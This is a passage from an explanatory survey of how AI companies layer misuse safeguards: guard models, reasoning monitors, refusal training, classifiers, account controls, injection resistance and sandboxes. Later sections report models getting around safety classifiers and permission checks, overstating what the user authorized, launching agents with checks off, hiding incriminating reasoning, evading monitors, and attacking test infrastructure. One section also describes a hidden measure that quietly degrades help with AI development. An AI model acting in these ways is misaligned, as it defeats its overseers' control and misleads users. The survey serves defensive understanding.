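| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, high effort | 82.0% | 63.0 s | 1,600 |

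The guards that read policies were more accurate than the plain classifiers, but reasoning explains little of the difference. Reasoning raised AdaGuard's score by 0.4 points and made it take more than four times as long. The gain was 1.6 points on policies outside its training data. gpt-oss-safeguard did much worse at high reasoning effort than at low, perhaps because some of its reasoning reached a length limit before it gave a verdict.

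These delays add up in an agent. Two hundred checks would take about three minutes with Llama Guard 3, 27 minutes with gpt-oss-safeguard at low effort, and three and a half hours at high effort. AdaGuard can decide for each policy whether to reason, but this mode still took nearly two-thirds as long as always reasoning.

Reasoning may be more valuable for making verdicts consistent. *LPG* (2026) changed the order of the rules in a policy, which should not change the verdict. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model without reasoning kept the same verdict 80% of the time, and the version that reasons did so 89% of the time.

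In *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard*, OpenAI warns that its reasoning guards can be slow and use a lot of computation, and that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate. A reasoning guard therefore makes most sense for a new policy with no training data yet, or as a later stage that checks only suspicious cases, as in Claude Code's classifier.

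Some newer guards reason without writing the reasoning out. *RealGuard* (2026) does this in the model's internal activations. Each check took 57 milliseconds, compared with 792 for a guard that wrote its reasoning and 29 for Llama Guard 3. *RealGuard* was also slightly more accurate than the guard with written reasoning. The much longer times in *AdaGuard* come from a different setup, so times are comparable only within each paper. For checking agents' actions, *Jev-Guard* (2026) was as accurate as a guard that generates text and had about a ninth of the delay. When a guard's reasoning is hidden, a blocked user or a reviewer has no written explanation to examine.

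### Checking the main model's reasoning

An input classifier runs before the main model starts reasoning, so it can't check the reasoning. An output classifier checks only the text its developer passes to it, which may be just the final answer. *ReasoningGuard* (2025) scores reasoning and answers separately when it tests guard models such as Llama Guard 3.

A check that reads only answers would miss many unsafe responses. In Li, Zhen and colleagues' results, 16.3% of responses contained something unsafe but only 10.8% had an unsafe answer, so about a third of the unsafe responses were unsafe only in the reasoning. The danger depends partly on who can read that reasoning. Users of an open model normally get it along with the answer, while companies with closed models usually hide it from users. In an agent, though, hidden reasoning can still lead to a harmful tool call.

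Hiding or summarizing the reasoning also deprives outside checkers of evidence. In OpenAI's cipher example, the prompt is in cipher and the user tells the model not to repeat the question. If the model had complied, the decoded question would have appeared only in the reasoning. OpenAI could have run a classifier on that text, but a company that receives only a summary might learn only that the model decoded a message.

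Checking a model's reasoning as well as its answer has drawbacks. If a model writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning and a 250-token answer, a classifier that checks both has to process five times as much text as one that checks only the answer. A short harmful passage is also a smaller share of that text, and so easier to miss. Reasoning about whether to refuse may describe the harm in detail, so a classifier trained only on answers could raise more false alarms. A sentence in which the model decides to refuse is also weak evidence that it will, because few such sentences changed the outcome in Ri and colleagues' tests.

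Latif and colleagues tried to train harmful content out of a model's reasoning. For harmful requests, their reward depended 75% on the safety of the answer and 25% on the safety of the reasoning. With only 30 training prompts, this made a 3-billion-parameter reasoning model safer and preserved most of its mathematical ability. But the same judge, Claude Opus 4.8, scored the model's outputs in both training and the final test, so the model may partly have learned that judge's preferences. Such training could also teach a model to keep suspicious words out of its reasoning while still giving harmful help, which would make the reasoning less useful for monitoring.

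## Which chat-era components developers still use

AI companies now combine many of the defenses discussed so far. The second key update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls this strategy "defence-in-depth". Developers put safeguards into training, the product and later monitoring, so that one failure does less damage.

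GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, a review that Isabella Duan and colleagues published in August 2026, groups current safeguards into five practices: filtering training data, post-training, monitoring, access control, and testing before release. Refusal training, classifiers and bans fit these categories. Rewriting the user's input, as paraphrasing and SmoothLLM do, isn't one of the five. The list is only weak evidence of what companies do, because "monitoring" is broad enough to include a perplexity filter.

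### What the companies have published

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) is the fullest recent account of a company's misuse defenses. A system card is a document released with a model that describes its tests and safeguards. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November with the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). In that card, OpenAI says it applied its strongest safeguards yet, according to Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026).

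Anthropic has published the design of its classifiers, along with posts and system cards for its Fable and Mythos models. Google has published less detail. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* has a section on misuse mitigations, and its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) applies an earlier version of the framework to a model that is no longer Google's newest. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, a critical review of earlier models, found that OpenAI and especially Anthropic gave reasonable outlines of their biology safeguards, but that the corresponding Google DeepMind report gave almost no information. Google DeepMind's later paper on probes for Gemini gives much more detail about one component.

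The table below leaves out Meta and Microsoft, but this gap doesn't mean they lack safeguards. Both belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. Its *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025) covers controls that members are collectively "employing or researching", so it doesn't establish that either company uses a particular one. Meta also has a safety report for its Muse Spark model, and it released Llama Guard and Prompt Guard for other developers, but releasing a classifier doesn't prove that Meta runs it in its own products.

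In the table, "none found" means that OpenAI's chapter on safeguards does not mention the component and that the comparison found no statement from Anthropic or Google that they use it. Their product documentation may still describe it, and any of the three may use it without saying so.

| Component | Documented by | Place in an agent product | What it reads now | What it triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
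| Refusal training | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google | Inside the model | The whole prompt, including tool results | Refusal or a safer answer |
| Safety instructions in the prompt | Google | In the model's prompt | – | A more cautious reply |
| Marking untrusted text | None found as a separate defense; OpenAI trains models to rank instructions by source | In the model's prompt | Web pages, files, tool results | The model ignores planted instructions |
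| Input classifiers | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google | Beside the model | Messages, or the model's activations | A slower check, a block or a weaker model |
| Output classifiers | OpenAI, Anthropic; Google documents "safety filters" | Beside the model, while it writes | The reply with its prompt, or the model's activations | A pause, a block or a weaker model |
| Bans and other account measures | OpenAI, Anthropic | At the account | Flags from many conversations | Closer monitoring, stricter refusals, suspension |
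| Rate limits | None found as a misuse defense | – | – | – |
| Perplexity filters | None found | – | – | – |
| Paraphrasing | None found at run time; Anthropic paraphrased examples to train classifiers | – | – | – |
| Random perturbation | None found | – | – | – |

Providers commonly limit how many requests a customer can send, if only to manage load, but OpenAI doesn't list rate limits among its measures against suspicious accounts.

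### Refusal training after chat

OpenAI now trains refusals partly in simulated agent tasks that it builds from real cybersecurity traffic. This training is meant to teach the model to avoid taking harmful actions as well as writing harmful text, and some of OpenAI's tests score the model's actions.

Whether a model refuses a request can also depend on the account. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that GPT-6 Astra refuses a broader range of security requests from accounts that OpenAI considers higher risk. For these accounts, it refuses most dual-use requests that it would normally answer. Two people can therefore send the same message and get different results, which a test with one anonymous prompt can't measure.

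On a fixed set of difficult jailbreaks, with no other safeguards running, Astra refused 91.5% of cybersecurity requests and 98.2% of the most severe biology requests. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59% and 10.3%. The comparison exaggerates the improvement because attacking models had written the prompts to get past earlier GPT models. But half the prompts came from an attacking model that OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training, so Astra hadn't simply learned that attacker's style.

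OpenAI also tested attackers that adapt over several turns. It counts the model as successful only if all $n$ attempts fail, and reports results for different values of $n$. Astra did better than earlier models on this test too. As a tradeoff, the share of harmless biology requests that the model didn't refuse fell slightly, from 98.9% to 97.8%.

A model's trained refusals can weaken from one version to the next. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes outside tests of several variants of the model, some with the biology classifiers switched off. One test used requests for help evading the checks that companies run on synthetic DNA orders. Earlier models had refused every such request even without classifiers, but an early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra refused only 2.1%. It sometimes replaced the dangerous sequence with a harmless one and then helped, which could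 still teach a user a method that works on dangerous sequences.

With the full production safeguards on, every variant refused all the requests. SecureBio reported the problem on October 30, and on November 6 OpenAI supplied a new variant that refused all the requests even without classifiers. The model came out on November 17.

A working classifier had made up for a missing refusal, which is the purpose of defense in depth. How often that happens depends on whether the two layers fail on the same requests. OpenAI trains its biology refusals separately from its classifiers to make shared failures less likely. Suppose the model wrongly answers 8.5% of jailbreaks, as Astra did in cybersecurity, and the classifiers miss 10% of all harmful replies. If the failures are independent, $0.085 \times 0.10$, or 0.85%, of the attacks get through. If the classifiers miss every reply that the model wrongly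 gives, 8.5% get through, the same as with no classifiers.

### Instructions and labels in the prompt

Google (2026) lists "conditional system instructions", a successor to the 2023 safety reminder, alongside safety filters among the protections it puts around a model. The name suggests that Google adds the instructions only in certain situations. If so, they may avoid some of the extra refusals that a permanent reminder caused in Mia and colleagues' agent.

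OpenAI relies on training to defend against planted instructions, known as injections. Its models learn that instructions from OpenAI or the developer outrank the user's, and that a web page or tool result has no authority to redirect the task. An automated attacker supplies injections during training. In OpenAI's tests, Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect injections, up from 96.23%, and 99.99% of users' attempts to override higher-ranking instructions.

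Even so, an agent that encountered 100 such injections would follow at least one about 19% of the time, if each one worked or failed independently. Most agents will encounter far fewer, but an attacker can plant many.

A model can rank instructions by source only if its prompt records where each piece of text came from, so some form of labeling has probably survived as part of the ordinary prompt format. The model now learns during training what the labels mean.

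Paraphrasing has also moved into training. Anthropic paraphrased the training examples for its first Constitutional Classifiers, and paraphrasing at that stage can't damage an agent's file paths and keys.

### One request through OpenAI's safeguards

Suppose a user asks Codex, running GPT-6 Astra, to break into the servers of a company that has not agreed to a test. The user claims to be an authorized tester and has found a jailbreak that sometimes works.

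Limits depend on the user's account before the model reads anything, and members of OpenAI's trusted access program for security work get looser ones than ordinary users. With this access, called Daybreak Blue, Astra completed 92% of tasks that required a program demonstrating a flaw, versus 2.4% under the standard safeguards. But on a separate test of arbitrary cyber requests, it fully completed only 3.5% even with Daybreak Blue. This user has a standard account, so typing a claim of authorization doesn't change the limits.

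A fast topical classifier scans the conversation only to decide whether its messages concern cybersecurity, biology or chemistry. It partly uses the model's activations. This request is plainly about cybersecurity, so the classifier sends the conversation to a slower model that OpenAI calls a safety reasoner, similar to gpt-oss-safeguard. The safety reasoner compares the model's response with a list of threats and blocks it if it falls in a high-risk category. For users without trusted access, the blocked categories include large-scale vulnerability searches by agents and combining several flaws into one attack.

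Astra itself should refuse jailbreaks. If one gets past its training, OpenAI has activation classifiers as another check for higher-risk uses. These monitor the model while it writes, and if they detect signs of harmful content, the system stops showing text to the user until a separate check decides whether the content is harmful. The system then blocks the reply or lets it continue, so a false alarm causes a short pause instead of a lost answer.

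Suppose all these checks fail and the agent proposes a command to scan the company's servers. OpenAI describes holding back text from the user, but doesn't specify whether a tool call also has to wait for the verdict. For an agent, holding back the tool call matters more, because the scan would run even if the user never read about it.

A separate monitor reads the agent's reasoning, its actions and the conversation. OpenAI introduced it mainly to catch agents that go beyond their instructions, for example by deleting data without permission, so it may be less suited to attacks that the user requested. OpenAI warns that harmful actions can occur before the monitor intervenes, because it runs alongside the agent. If it detects a serious problem, it can pause or end the conversation. Users of ChatGPT or Codex can sometimes review the action and resume, but API tasks stop.

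OpenAI committed significant compute to running this monitor on Astra's tool use, a considerable change from the chat-era assumption that a provider has the compute for only one check. Coverage still depends on the interface, because some API requests carry no lasting conversation identifier. For those requests, the monitor can raise an alert but can't connect the steps into one trajectory or pause it. The model's reasoning is also becoming less reliable as evidence. OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to put incriminating information in its reasoning, and that it could sometimes evade monitors when testers told it to.

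After the session, flags count toward the account's risk level. Repeated attempts to combine exploits can lead to a deeper automated review and sometimes a human review. OpenAI may then monitor the account more closely, apply the stricter refusals, suggest the trusted access program, remove access to advanced capabilities or ban the user. Companies that build on the API can attach an identifier for each of their users, so that OpenAI can act against one person without cutting off the whole product.

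OpenAI reports that with the safeguards on, variations on known attacks produced no working exploits in its benchmark. Its search for new methods found jailbreaks that got help with exploit development, and OpenAI added mitigations for them. Just running the target model took about 200,000 GPU-hours in part of this search. Four outside companies found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity, even though testers were told which stage had blocked them. In biology, SecureBio found that the complete system refused 82.9% of the requests it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and allowed 95.3% of harmless ones, down from 99%.

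Anthropic's stack has the same broad outline. The company trains its models to decline harmful requests, runs classifiers during the conversation and looks for patterns of misuse afterward. The main difference is that Fable 5 switches to a weaker model after a flag. Anthropic later acknowledged that at launch this affected almost all biology questions.

### Permissions and sandboxes

When every classifier misses an attack, the damage depends on what the agent can do. Tool permissions determine which actions it may take and which need approval. A sandbox is an isolated environment that restricts which files, programs and network connections the agent can reach. If Codex has no network access in the example above, the scan fails even though the jailbreak worked. These limits don't depend on anyone recognizing harmful intent, but they are much less useful if the user controls the settings and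 wants the attack to succeed.

Capable models can also look for ways around such limits. Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.1 reports rare cases in internal use where the model worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorized. Very rarely, it started other agents with the permission checks turned off. Anthropic puts the frequency at under 0.01% of monitored completions. The same card reports that Mythos 5.1 accepts unverifiable claims of authorization somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5 does, so the model layer also got weaker against false claims of that kind.

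OpenAI built a test from hacking tasks in which a model could attack the surrounding infrastructure instead of doing its assigned work. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of runs without production safeguards, and Astra in none. The result is reassuring, but it comes from one kind of simulated environment.

After the Hugging Face break-in in July, OpenAI concluded that sandboxes alone could not contain highly capable models, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* lists sandboxing alongside alignment, blocking safeguards and monitoring.

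### What outsiders can't check

OpenAI's public chapter summarizes an internal Safeguards Report and sensibly omits details that might help attackers, so a component's absence from the chapter is weak evidence that OpenAI doesn't use it. Similarly, Google DeepMind tested perplexity filters and paraphrasing on Gemini, but readers can't tell from those experiments whether either defense went into a product.

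An outsider who sends a jailbreak to a finished product learns only whether it worked. A refusal could come from the model, an input classifier, an output classifier or the account's history. Only an evaluator with the classifiers switched off could have noticed the missing refusals that SecureBio found. But AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) ran with the cyber safeguards disabled, so it measures what the models can do and not how well OpenAI protects them.

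Some safeguards act without notifying the user. Fable 5's main filters for cybersecurity and biology do notify users when triggered, according to Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*. But Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, drew attention to a separate measure that made Claude less effective at helping people develop advanced language models. Users who got a poor answer could not tell whether this measure or an ordinary mistake had caused it. Two days after the launch, the changelog in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) noted that a previous version had described the safeguard's initial form, so people who had read that version could soon have had outdated information.

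Samadi's *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* argues that readers should be able to follow a system card from a measured behavior to a safety claim, then to the safeguards and the remaining risk. It finds that system cards only partly allow this. To judge whether a component is obsolete, a reader would also need to know what happens when the developer removes it. Without that information, outsiders can't tell whether a perplexity filter is redundant because the classifiers catch everything it does, or may be worth keeping because it stops a few unusual attacks with almost no overhead.

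Coding agents routinely copy file paths and Git identifiers accurately, so their providers can't be rewriting everything the agents read or blocking every improbable string. But a provider could use a perplexity score as one input to a classifier. It could also test altered copies of a few suspicious prompts while the agent works from the original, and nobody outside the company could tell.
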